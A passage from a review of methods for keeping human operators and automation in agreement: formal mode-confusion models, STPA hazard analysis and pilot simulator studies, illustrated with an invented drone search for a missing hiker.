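The same method works for the search with three drones. The model here is invented, like the search itself. It has two plans: plan 1, and plan 2, which the team controller computes if drone B fails. Four variables hold plan numbers, with 0 for none:

- **Waiting:** the plan at the approval gate.
- **Running:** the plan the drones are following.
- **Read:** the plan the operator has read but not yet answered.
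- **Believed:** the plan the operator thinks is running.

Four events can change these variables. When the operator reads a request, "read" takes the value of "waiting". If drone B fails before launch, the controller replaces the waiting plan 1 with plan 2. When the operator approves, the controller starts whatever plan is waiting, the operator believes that the plan they read has started, and "read" and "waiting" return to 0. If drone B fails in flight, the controller switches from plan 1 to plan 2 without requesting approval. The operator's view matches the controller's when "believed" equals "running".

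Two sequences break that condition:

| Step | Waiting | Running | Read | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **New plan arrives during reading** | | | | |
| Operator reads plan 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drone B fails before launch | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator approves | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Repair without asking** | | | | |
| Operator reads plan 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator approves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
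| Drone B fails in flight | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both sequences end with plan 2 running while the operator believes plan 1 is running. With a version check, each approval carries the number of the plan the operator read, and the controller starts a plan only if that number matches the one waiting. In the first sequence, the approval carries a 1 while plan 2 is waiting, so the controller refuses the approval.

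The operator must be able to see the refusal. If the controller silently drops the approval, the operator believes that plan 1 has started while the drones are still on the ground, which is another mismatch. If the operator instead sees the refusal and has to read plan 2 before answering again, and drone B never fails in flight, the model can reach only seven states. These are few enough to check by hand, and the operator's view matches the controller's in all of them.

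Allowing drone B to fail in flight adds an eighth state to the model, in which plan 2 is running but the operator believes plan 1 is. The version check doesn't help because it examines approvals, and the plan changed without anyone approving it.

One way to fix the second failure is to require the operator's approval for every repair. The operator and controller then both treat plan 1 as running until the operator answers, but plan 1 includes a broken drone. Another is to let the controller switch plans at once and refuse any order that carries an old plan number. This works like the light in Rushby's cockpit, but it doesn't help when the operator fails to give an order. For example, if no ground party had walked the north sector, an operator who believed drone A was searching it would have no reason to send one.

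*What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes the second failure, which happened during a drone test flight in July 2011. The drone was to fly to three waypoints in turn. When it began to rain during the first leg, a safety pilot took manual control. While trying to land, the pilot accidentally flew over the first waypoint, so the software marked the first leg as complete and moved on to the second. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back and the drone headed for the second waypoint. The crew expected it to resume the first leg and began to panic. None of the dozen or so other team members present worked out what the drone was doing.

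To remedy such cases, Pizziol and colleagues propose making the change a shared decision or telling the other side about it. They note that telling a person has an uncertain effect, because the person may miss or misread the message.

The invented model leaves out the contents of plans, so an operator who believes plan 2 is active but misunderstands it counts as agreeing with the controller. Including the contents would soon make the model very large. With ten drones and ten sectors, one drone to a sector, there are about 13 trillion ways to pair the controller's assignment with the one the operator believes is in place. Model checkers of Rushby's time routinely listed tens of millions of states, and often covered far more by handling sets of states at once. An analyst would still do better to include only the details that affect safety, such as which sector nobody is searching.

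### What unreliable messages rule out

The model also treats an approval as a single step, in which the operator presses a button and the plan starts. In practice, the approval crosses a radio link that may lose it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes how the possibility of lost messages affects agreement. In the paper, a machine "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits the machine's own record of events. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

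An older puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not go ahead without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and no number of confirmations is enough for both generals to go ahead.

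To prove this, suppose some number of delivered messages is enough, and take the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because B would then know nothing of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The generals only ever attack together, so the other general must attack even if the message is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

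The operator and controller would face the two generals' problem if they had to switch to plan 2 simultaneously, each only when sure that the other was switching. An approval gate only requires the controller to wait for approval before starting plan 2, which guarantees that plan 2 never runs unapproved, even over an unreliable link. If the link loses the approval, plan 1 continues. But the operator doesn't know whether plan 2 has started until a confirmation arrives, and the link can lose that too, so the gate can't guarantee that the operator always knows which plan is running.

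Halpern and Moses show that, even with reliable delivery, full common knowledge requires events that both sides can be sure happen simultaneously, which practical systems cannot guarantee. Weaker kinds of agreement are still possible, such as agreement within a known time or eventual agreement. If every notice of a plan change reaches the operator's console within eight seconds, an operator whose screen shows plan 1 at 14:10:10 can be sure that plan 1 was still running at 14:10:02. If the link can lose notices, the controller can repeat each one until the console confirms it. The notice will eventually arrive unless the link fails permanently, but there is no deadline. A screen that shows the time of the controller's last message lets the operator see how old the information is.

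*Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a new definition of common knowledge under which familiar analyses still apply in changing situations where the traditional kind never arises.

### Four causes of disagreement

A lost message is one way the operator's view can become wrong. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, classify the causes more generally, using a narrower definition of mode confusion. Rushby's invariant requires the two views to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the system, as the user perceives it, never does anything the user's mental model rules out and always does what the model requires. An operator who knows that the controller may choose either plan 2 or plan 3 after a failure will not be surprised by either, but has to keep both possibilities in mind until one is ruled out.

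Their definition compares two descriptions, the system as perceived and the system as the user expects it to be, after reducing both to what matters for safety. An error can enter at four points. They recommend a remedy for each, and the examples here apply them to the drone search:

| Cause | Example in the drone search | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the system | The operator thinks every new plan needs approval | Document the system's behaviour fully and precisely |
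| Wrong idea of what matters for safety | The operator knows that repairs can drop a sector but treats this as a detail | Mark the safety-relevant behaviour separately |
| Wrong observation | The notice about plan 2 appears during a radio call | Check that users can perceive each important event and actually notice it |
| Wrong processing | The operator reads the notice, then forgets it | Reduce the number of possible behaviours the user must track |

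Bredereke and Lankenau tested their approach on a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. The mental model came from Lankenau, who had used the wheelchair extensively. Writing the model down exposed one problem before any program ran: a user can't see obstacles behind them, so the wheelchair sometimes brakes for no apparent reason. The model checker then found two problems that were new to both researchers. In one, Lankenau had wrongly believed that the wheels always straighten when the wheelchair stops. The other arose because a user feels the joystick move immediately but feels the wheelchair respond only after a delay.

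After the researchers made corrections, largely to their description of the user, a search of roughly 100,000 states found no further mode confusion. This proof applies only to one expert's mental model. The approach also allows only one human and one automated controller, so it would have to be extended to cover an operator, a rescue coordinator and a team controller.

### Can anyone write down an operator's mental model?

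All of these results depend on a written version of the operator's mental model, and an accurate one is hard to obtain. Operators learn and forget, and they may describe one belief in an interview but act on another. If the written model is wrong, the model checker may report disagreements that no operator would experience and miss some that many would.

Rushby replies that the method looks for faults in a design, so it doesn't need the exact beliefs of any one person. An analyst can use a mental model that training material would naturally produce. If even that reasonable model leads to a surprise, the design should be re-examined. In a 2001 passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, Rushby goes further and argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately".

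The Boeing 737 MAX supports that stronger claim. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues compared how the aircraft's trim system worked with what its pilots could have predicted. An electric motor moves part of the tail to push the nose up or down. Pulling back on the control column stops the motor if a faulty autopilot is driving the nose down, but not if a different program, called MCAS, is doing so. A pilot who doesn't know which program is active cannot predict whether pulling back will help. This can be shown without interviewing pilots, because any mental model would fail without that information. However, Barshi and colleagues carried out the analysis after two fatal crashes, when they knew which part of the aircraft to examine.

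Rushby's reply is convincing when the search finds a fault, but much less so when it finds none, because a clean result covers only the mental model the analyst wrote. Rushby also acknowledges that the method does not address operators who have trouble recalling the right model or have too many demands on their attention. The operator who missed the notice about plan 2 while on the radio is in the second group.

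Rushby suggests another use of the method that avoids some of this difficulty. The analyst looks for the simplest mental model that accurately tracks the system's behavior. If even that model needs many states, the system is probably too complex for people to operate reliably, regardless of what any particular operator believes.

### Predicted conflicts tested on pilots

The best test of such predictions is to put people in the predicted situations, as Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) did with ten pilots in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*. They object to Rushby's reliance on assumed mental models and instead use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. One token marks the autopilot's actual mode, and another marks the mode the pilot should believe it is in, given the pilot's own actions and the notices the pilot has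 seen.

Both tokens move when the pilot changes the mode, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes it without the pilot noticing. An event that needs both tokens in the old mode can then never happen, and software can find such blocked events automatically. The method assumes that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic, and the analyst has to decide which notifications the pilot will miss.

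The researchers designed an autopilot for the study, and their analysis predicted three conflicts. In the first, the pilot orders level flight, but the autopilot climbs because the aircraft is close to its maximum speed. In the second, a brief overspeed disconnects the autopilot, and the overspeed alarm drowns out the disconnection warning. In the third, the pilot orders a descent, but the autopilot levels off because its speed protection requires a climb while the target altitude is below the aircraft.

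The pilots had between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience. They knew the purpose of the study, and during an hour of training they had practised recovering from all three situations. The 15-minute test flight followed immediately.

| Predicted conflict | Pilots who encountered it | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnects | 10 | 10 | 7 |
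| Level flight instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots failed to resolve 19 of the 28 conflicts, even though they had just practised them. Their responses differed greatly across the three conflict scenarios, which the formal analysis had not distinguished. The first conflict came soon after take-off, when the pilots were busy entering instructions, and most did not notice it. The second came while they were watching the altimeter for the aircraft to reach its target altitude. In the third, most noticed that something was wrong but could not explain it, and all but one said afterwards that the autopilot had failed.

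The analysis therefore identified places where pilots had trouble, but did not predict how much trouble they would have. All ten pilots met the conflicts in the same order, so the effects of workload, practice and the conflicts themselves are hard to separate. The study measured only the predicted conflicts, so it doesn't show how many the analysis missed. Pizziol and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the analysis finds every conflict.

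### Learned models of the operator

Another response to the objection is to have software build the model of the person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) applied this to a driver following another car. A learning program fed a simulated driver different sequences of distances to the car ahead, recorded how it accelerated or braked, and built a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions that reproduced the driver's behaviour. A second program then searched for a control strategy that would prevent a collision whatever the modelled driver did. In the resulting strategy, the car does not intervene when the distance is safe, warns the driver when risk rises, and brakes when a crash is close.

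This method can explore rare situations that records of ordinary driving would miss. It also replaces the analyst's guess about behaviour with a simulation based on psychological research. But the simulated driver is itself a model, and the study included no human drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose feeding any failures back into the learning program to improve the driver model, but had not yet done so. To model a drone operator, the simulation would also have to reproduce how people read plans and miss notices, which is harder than reproducing how they keep their distance from a car.

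### Repairing differing beliefs during the mission

All the methods so far look for problems in advance. A machine can also estimate its partner's beliefs during the task and decide when to speak. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) presents such a method for robots. In its example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person fetches coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this.

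The robot's software stores several possible versions of the task's rules and ranks how plausible each one seems to the robot and to the person. If the person doesn't seem to know the rule about containers, the robot can wait for the person to choose a drink and then fetch the matching container. It can also explain the rule, announce that it is planning on coffee, or ask what the person intends.

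The software chooses by simulating up to the next three physical actions and scoring each option from 0 for failure to 1 for success. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for an explanation or question and by 0.85 for an announcement, to discourage unnecessary talking. An explanation that would lead to certain success therefore scores 0.9, and the robot stays silent only if it expects a higher score without speaking. Any action that would contradict the partner's beliefs scores 0, so the robot has to explain a surprising action before taking it.

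Zhang and Williams tested the method on pairs of software agents, including in search-and-rescue tasks. They compared it with a version that assumes both partners already share the same beliefs about the plan. Given enough computing time, the method succeeded more often and made fewer fatal mistakes. When it failed, it usually had not found a good action in time and did nothing.

In the drone search, this method would have made the controller explain plan 2 before drone A turned towards the middle sector. However, it assumes that each partner observes everything the other does, including every explanation. So the controller would have treated the operator as informed about plan 2 as soon as the notice appeared, even though the operator was still on the radio.

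## Hazard analysis of teams with several controllers

Hazard analysis doesn't require a description of every state of the system, so it can cover more than the one operator and one controller in Bredereke and Lankenau's method. The analyst starts from the harm to prevent, works back to the commands that could cause it, and then asks why a person or program might give them.

### Accidents as failures of control

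Older forms of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that break. The analyst lists the failures that could lead to an accident, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the estimates. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her theory, an accident happens when the people and software in charge of a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as specified.

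Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for analysts, describe a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

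The automation had not registered the landing, and the pilots did not know that. Each was acting on a process model, a controller's own picture of the state of what it controls. For a person, this is the same thing as a mental model. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model can come to differ from reality:

- The controller receives wrong information.
- It receives correct information but misreads or ignores it.
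- The information arrives late or not at all.
- The design never provided the information.

In the handbook's main example, an automatic brake may fail to act during a landing because the anti-skid function briefly makes the wheel-speed signal drop to zero. The software then treats the aircraft as stopped, although the signal was correct.

Both controllers in the search for the hiker had a flawed process model. A louder notice might have helped the operator, who missed the change of plan, but the team controller needed a new source of information to learn about the ground party. Drone B's motor was the only part that broke, and the team controller handled that failure as designed.

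### The steps of STPA

Leveson's theory is the basis of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst begins by listing losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. For the search, these might be the hiker's death, an injury to someone on the ground and the destruction of a drone.

The next list contains hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that nobody is searching a sector where the hiker may be. A motor failure in drone B is only one possible cause of this hazard, and an analyst who lists it at this stage may overlook the others. The weather doesn't belong on the list either, because the designers can't control it.

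The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. It shows the commands each controller can give, whether or not anyone obeys them. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that can give a command but lacks the feedback needed to choose it safely.

In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) drew such a diagram for one operator and several drones. The operator has process models of the team controller, the drones and the mission. The team controller has models of the drones and the mission but none of the operator. It monitors the operator's commands but has nowhere to record that the operator missed a notice.

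With the diagram finished, the analyst goes through each command and asks when it would be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk of losing control of AI systems, stresses that a command becomes unsafe only in a particular context. There are four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't give a command that the situation requires.
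- It gives a command that the situation makes unsafe.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It keeps the command in force for too long or ends it too soon.

Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true situation rather than anyone's belief about it. "The operator approves plan 2 while a helicopter is in the way" is a proper entry. The analyst covers what the operator believed about the helicopter in the last step, when writing causal scenarios. Each scenario explains either why a controller would give the unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect, for example because the radio link lost it.

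The analyst keeps an unsafe command on the list even if the design includes a safeguard against it, since the safeguard may also fail.

### Four ways "approve plan" can be unsafe

This table is a constructed example of the method, applied to one command in the drone search. In this version of the search, the operator must approve every new plan, and a rescue helicopter has joined.

| Approval | Situation that makes it unsafe | Operator's process model | Team controller's process model |
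|---|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The middle sector has no drone, and plan 2 would send one | Plan 2 has already started, because the old software made repairs without asking | Plan 2 is waiting for approval |
| **Given when unsafe** | The helicopter is crossing the middle sector at drone A's planned height | The controller knows about the helicopter, and plan 2 keeps drone A clear of it | The air over the middle sector is empty |
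| **Given too late** | Too little daylight is left for drone A to search the middle | The request can wait until the radio call ends | Plan 2 works only if drone A leaves within three minutes |
| **In force too long** | The helicopter has landed just outside the south sector, and the controller may still move the boundary | Permission to move boundaries ended when plan 2 replaced plan 1 | Permission to move boundaries lasts until 15:00 under any plan |

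The operator who approves plan 2 with a helicopter in the way knows where the helicopter is, but wrongly assumes that the controller took it into account. A better map of the airspace wouldn't correct that assumption. The approval request would have to list the aircraft that the controller took into account when it computed the plan.

Johnson and colleagues analysed nearly the same command, "Approve COA" (course of action). They marked the question of duration as not applicable because approval in their system is a single event, like pressing a button. An approval that also covers later changes has a duration. An analyst could instead list "approve" and "withdraw approval" as separate commands. The last row of the table would then become a withdrawal that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas use a braking example to show that either way of writing the commands leads to the same problems.

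The published analysis produced 130 causal scenarios for the whole system. Johnson and colleagues describe three that could lead to an approval coming too late. In one, a request becomes urgent after it reaches the operator, but nothing on the screen changes. In another, the plan stops fitting the mission between approval and execution, perhaps because the system let the operator approve it far in advance or because the command reached the drones late.

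In the remaining scenario, a controller updates its proposal so often that the operator can never finish judging it. Suppose the operator needs 40 seconds to read a plan and the controller replaces it every 20 seconds. The version check from the formal model of the search would then refuse every approval as out of date. That model had only two plans, so this problem could not appear in it. Freezing a proposal while the operator reads it would solve the problem, but the plan might be out of date by the time the operator approves it.

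Johnson and colleagues call for a new round of analysis after every change to the design. Their first round produced 65 recommendations and 64 open questions. One of these questions is which controller has to check, between approval and execution, that a command is still appropriate.

### Commands that are unsafe only in combination

In ordinary STPA, each unsafe command belongs to one controller. Suppose the operator and the rescue coordinator can each recall any drone to recharge. With drone B out of action, the operator recalls drone A and expects drone C to keep searching. At the same moment, the coordinator recalls C and expects A to keep searching. Either order alone would leave one drone searching, but together they leave none. Conflicting orders contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

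Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends the method to such cases under the name STPA-Teaming. The analyst examines combinations of commands for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. With two controllers and two commands, each controller either gives or withholds each command, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In one of them, neither the operator nor the coordinator issues a recall because each expects the other to do so, and the batteries run out.

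The same gap can occur between a person and a program. Thomas (2024) lists protections for flight tests of autonomous drones. The software agent disables itself if it exceeds set limits, and a remote pilot can disable it at any time. Neither will stop the drone if the pilot waits for the agent to disable itself while a faulty reading shows that the agent is within its limits.

The timing of handovers can create further hazards. If one operator gives up control at 14:00 and the next takes over at 14:02, nobody can approve plans during those two minutes. If the new operator takes over before the old one has left, both can give orders, and each may think the other's orders came from the software.

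The number of combinations grows quickly. Three controllers who share ten commands have 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion, even without considering timing. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable by treating the commands more abstractly, and it automates part of the analysis.

The analyst uses the nine interactions listed in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) to explain how an unsafe combination could arise. Controllers can coordinate as equals, complete parts of each other's control loops and keep their process models aligned. They can share authority or hand it over, and their authority can change during the mission. The team can also change its chain of command, membership and communication links.

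Plan mismatch is a failure to keep process models aligned, but a problem in any of the other interactions, such as a lost communication link, can cause it. Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found more of these features in systems still being designed than in those already in service. They note that the sample doesn't represent all systems.

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, because Kopeikin both designed and applied it, and a second analysis might well find something new with any method.

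### Norwegian operators with up to three drones

Most of these analyses describe designs on paper, but *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) also uses recordings of people at work. It covers a course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that certifies operators to manage up to three drones. The five-day course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of real flights. A mission operator assigns tasks and watches the results, while a vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. The two regularly swap roles.

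The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes, instructors' debriefs and structured post-exercise reviews. Their results focus on two sessions on 1 February 2024, shortly before the examination. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the operators completed the other in low cloud and poor visibility.

Stensrud and colleagues analysed the data with STPA-Coordination, an extension of STPA that Kip Johnson developed at MIT in 2017 in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. The analyst checks nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. These elements are separate from Kopeikin's nine interactions. Stensrud and colleagues report breakdowns in all nine elements and describe three problems in more detail.

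Operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, especially while swapping roles. This delayed some tasks. The mismatch over who may change the plan arose even though the two people could talk to each other.

The system's spoken alerts, such as "new detection", were useful but at times came too fast when several drones were in the air. Operators then missed cues or responded late. A design that announces every change of plan could have the same problem.

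Operators were also unsure which sensor the system would favour and whether a task would persist. In the search for the hiker, the equivalent question would be whether drone A returns to its sector after recharging or waits for a new order. Faulty equipment did not cause this uncertainty, since the automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery.

Stensrud and colleagues recommend a display that clearly shows the status of each task and who has authority to give orders, along with more training with changing scenarios. They also conclude that the measures they derived improved operators' grasp of authority and of the drones' behaviour. However, they give no measurements from before and after the changes, had no comparison group, and don't report how many operators took part or how often each problem occurred.

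Two sessions on one day, in unusual weather, can't establish how common these problems are. Finding breakdowns in all nine elements is also less striking because the method directs the analyst to look for a problem under each heading. None of the problems was serious enough to keep the operators from complying with the syllabus in either session. The study does show that role confusion, alert overload and doubts about task persistence occur even among trained people working with only three real drones.

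### Ways to fail, and how often

If the analyst has described the system correctly, an STPA scenario shows a way the design can fail, but not how often it will. One of the 130 scenarios in the analysis by Johnson and colleagues might happen every week and another never. The number of scenarios also doesn't measure how dangerous a design is, since a more detailed analysis of the same design would produce a longer list.

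Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out likelihood. They argue that software and people don't fail at random as a worn part does, so a probability of their failure means little. They also cite a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that expected cells to vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) makes a related criticism of the US defence department's risk matrix, which sorts hazards into categories, arguing that hazards nobody can quantify tend to be overlooked until an accident happens.

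These are good reasons to distrust invented probabilities, but they don't help a designer who can fix only ten problems out of 130. The designer can rank scenarios by the loss they lead to, but every row in the constructed table could end in someone's death, so the ranking wouldn't separate a missed request from a misplaced helicopter.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing broke. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know about a past accident involving the system, and they found its cause only with STPA. These comparisons are the most persuasive because hindsight could not guide the analysts, but the handbook gives no figures for them and refers readers to presentations at workshops on the method.

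Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with an official hazard analysis of bringing drones into military and civil flight operations, and reported additional dangerous scenarios and recommendations. Leveson supervised both Johnson's thesis and Kopeikin's, so much of this evidence comes from the group that created the method. In these comparisons, an extra scenario also counts in a method's favour whether or not it would ever occur.

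Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time than older methods, but it still takes a fair amount of work. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, spent 54 hours modelling a single case, a drone that flies as a wingman to a crewed aircraft. They found that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system.

That reliance on the analyst means a finished table may still be incomplete. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that the growing complexity of distributed systems exposes a fundamental limitation of STPA. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but the proof doesn't cover the situations in which a command becomes unsafe, which the analyst still has to think of. An analyst who didn't know that a rescue helicopter might join a drone search could fill in all four rows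 for "approve plan" and leave the helicopter out.

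## Simulator experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers

To measure how often operators approve bad plans, researchers have to watch them work. Aviation researchers have done this since the early 1990s, mostly by planting problems in simulated flights and recording which ones professional pilots noticed.

### Pilots who could not predict the automation

Sarter and Woods began by collecting reports of problems from Boeing 737-300 pilots. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. With such a low response rate, pilots with complaints may be overrepresented, which makes the incidents the respondents described more useful than the percentages.

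In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew knew which flight plan was active but left the old cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

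Sarter and Woods then built a simulated flight around problems of this kind. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew aircraft with this sort of automation and averaged about 1,000 hours in them, and six were finishing their training. An instructor sat in the other seat and also acted as air traffic control. At quiet moments, the pilots answered questions about what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

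Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when they had to predict the automation or get out of one of its modes:

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who got it fully right |
|---|---|
| Say how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 of 20 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the take-off run | 5 of 20 |
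| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode late in the descent | 3 of 20 |

To abort a take-off below 64 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttles, which otherwise push the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the approach mode, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. When air traffic control tells a pilot to turn away from another aircraft, the pilot has no time to try several methods.

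The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The captain in the MD-88 case had a similar problem with a window that went blank. A plan display that drops the north sector from its list of assignments would repeat this mistake, while a line reading "North: nobody" would show the operator that no one is assigned there.

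Another error resembles a problem with approvals even more closely. Five of the six trainees and two of the fourteen experienced pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would use it, so the aircraft did not follow their new instructions. An operator who edits plan 2 and never presses the final button would be in the same position.

Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more serious ones, than they had expected from surveys. Some pilots had been unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A rescue service therefore can't rely on asking its operators whether they understand the team controller.

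The rates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary flights because the researchers chose events where they expected trouble. The rates are also imprecise. Four correct answers out of 20 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 42%. A pilot who leaves a step out of a spoken answer might still remember it while operating the throttles, although real emergencies also allow less time to think than the quiet moments when the researchers asked their questions.

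### What pilots want from automation

In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots about three approaches that differ in how much the automation does without asking: management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

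Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure was high, workload was high or the task was not very critical. Each condition makes sense alone, but together they can conflict. When drone B fails over the sector where the hiker probably is, the operator has little time, which favours letting the controller act, but a great deal is at stake, which favours making it ask first.

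Many pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson mentions another study of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding involved reprogramming the automation, and the rest involved taking manual control. Likewise, an operator may find it easy to reject plan 2 by pressing "no" but hard to get an acceptable plan 3 from the controller.

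A survey of this kind measures what pilots want. Requiring their consent gives them control only if they notice when the automation proposes something wrong, and Olson and Sarter tested separately whether they do.

### Thirty pilots who had to consent

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes an experiment in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control gave the pilot a series of instructions, called clearances, and the automation proposed how to carry them out. The automation was supposed to act only with the pilot's consent. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in. The researchers varied the time pressure and the design of the display.

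The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they let the automation go ahead even though they could have refused.

How often they noticed depended on the kind of conflict. Olson and Sarter divide conflicts into two groups in an earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong for the situation. In an implementation conflict, the instruction may be fine, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want. The table applies these definitions to the search for the hiker.

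| Conflict | Definition | Invented example in the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: inappropriate** | The instruction clashes with a rule or another constraint | Plan 2 sends drone A into closed airspace |
| **Goal: impossible** | The instruction does not fit the current state | Plan 2 gives a sector to drone B, whose motor has failed |
| **Implementation: less** | The automation does less than expected | Drone A searches only half of the middle sector |
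| **Implementation: more** | The automation does more than expected | Moving drone A also cancels drone C's recharging stop |
| **Implementation: different** | The automation does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way | Drone A flies to the middle sector along the helicopter's route |

The pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts. To catch a goal conflict, they could compare the clearance with something they already knew or could look up. For example, a clearance to descend to 12,000 feet conflicts with an altimeter reading of 10,000 feet. To catch an implementation conflict, the pilot has to predict what the automation will do with the clearance, find out what it is actually going to do, and compare the two. From the pilots' behaviour and what they said while flying, Olson and Sarter concluded that the pilots had difficulty predicting what the automation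 would do and that it gave them poor feedback about what it was going to do.

Pilots were most likely to miss an implementation conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Their habit of checking only what they expect to change helps explain this. They are already looking where an expected change should appear, so they can notice if it is missing, but an extra change can appear anywhere, and they have no reason to look for it. For example, some flight computers delete altitude restrictions after a change of runway. A pilot who checks only that the new runway is in the computer will find it there and may not notice that the restrictions are gone.

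Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on the same problem, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who assumes that the controller is right has less reason to examine a clearance. The effect of low trust in the automation is more surprising, because distrust ought to make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and are therefore worse at predicting it. If so, warning drone operators that the team controller makes mistakes would not be enough to make them good at finding those mistakes.

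### Loading an instruction without typing it

Asking people only to consent to an instruction can also remove work that used to make them read it. Pilots traditionally hear a clearance over the radio and enter it by hand. A data link sends clearances as digital messages, which the aircraft can load into its computers automatically.

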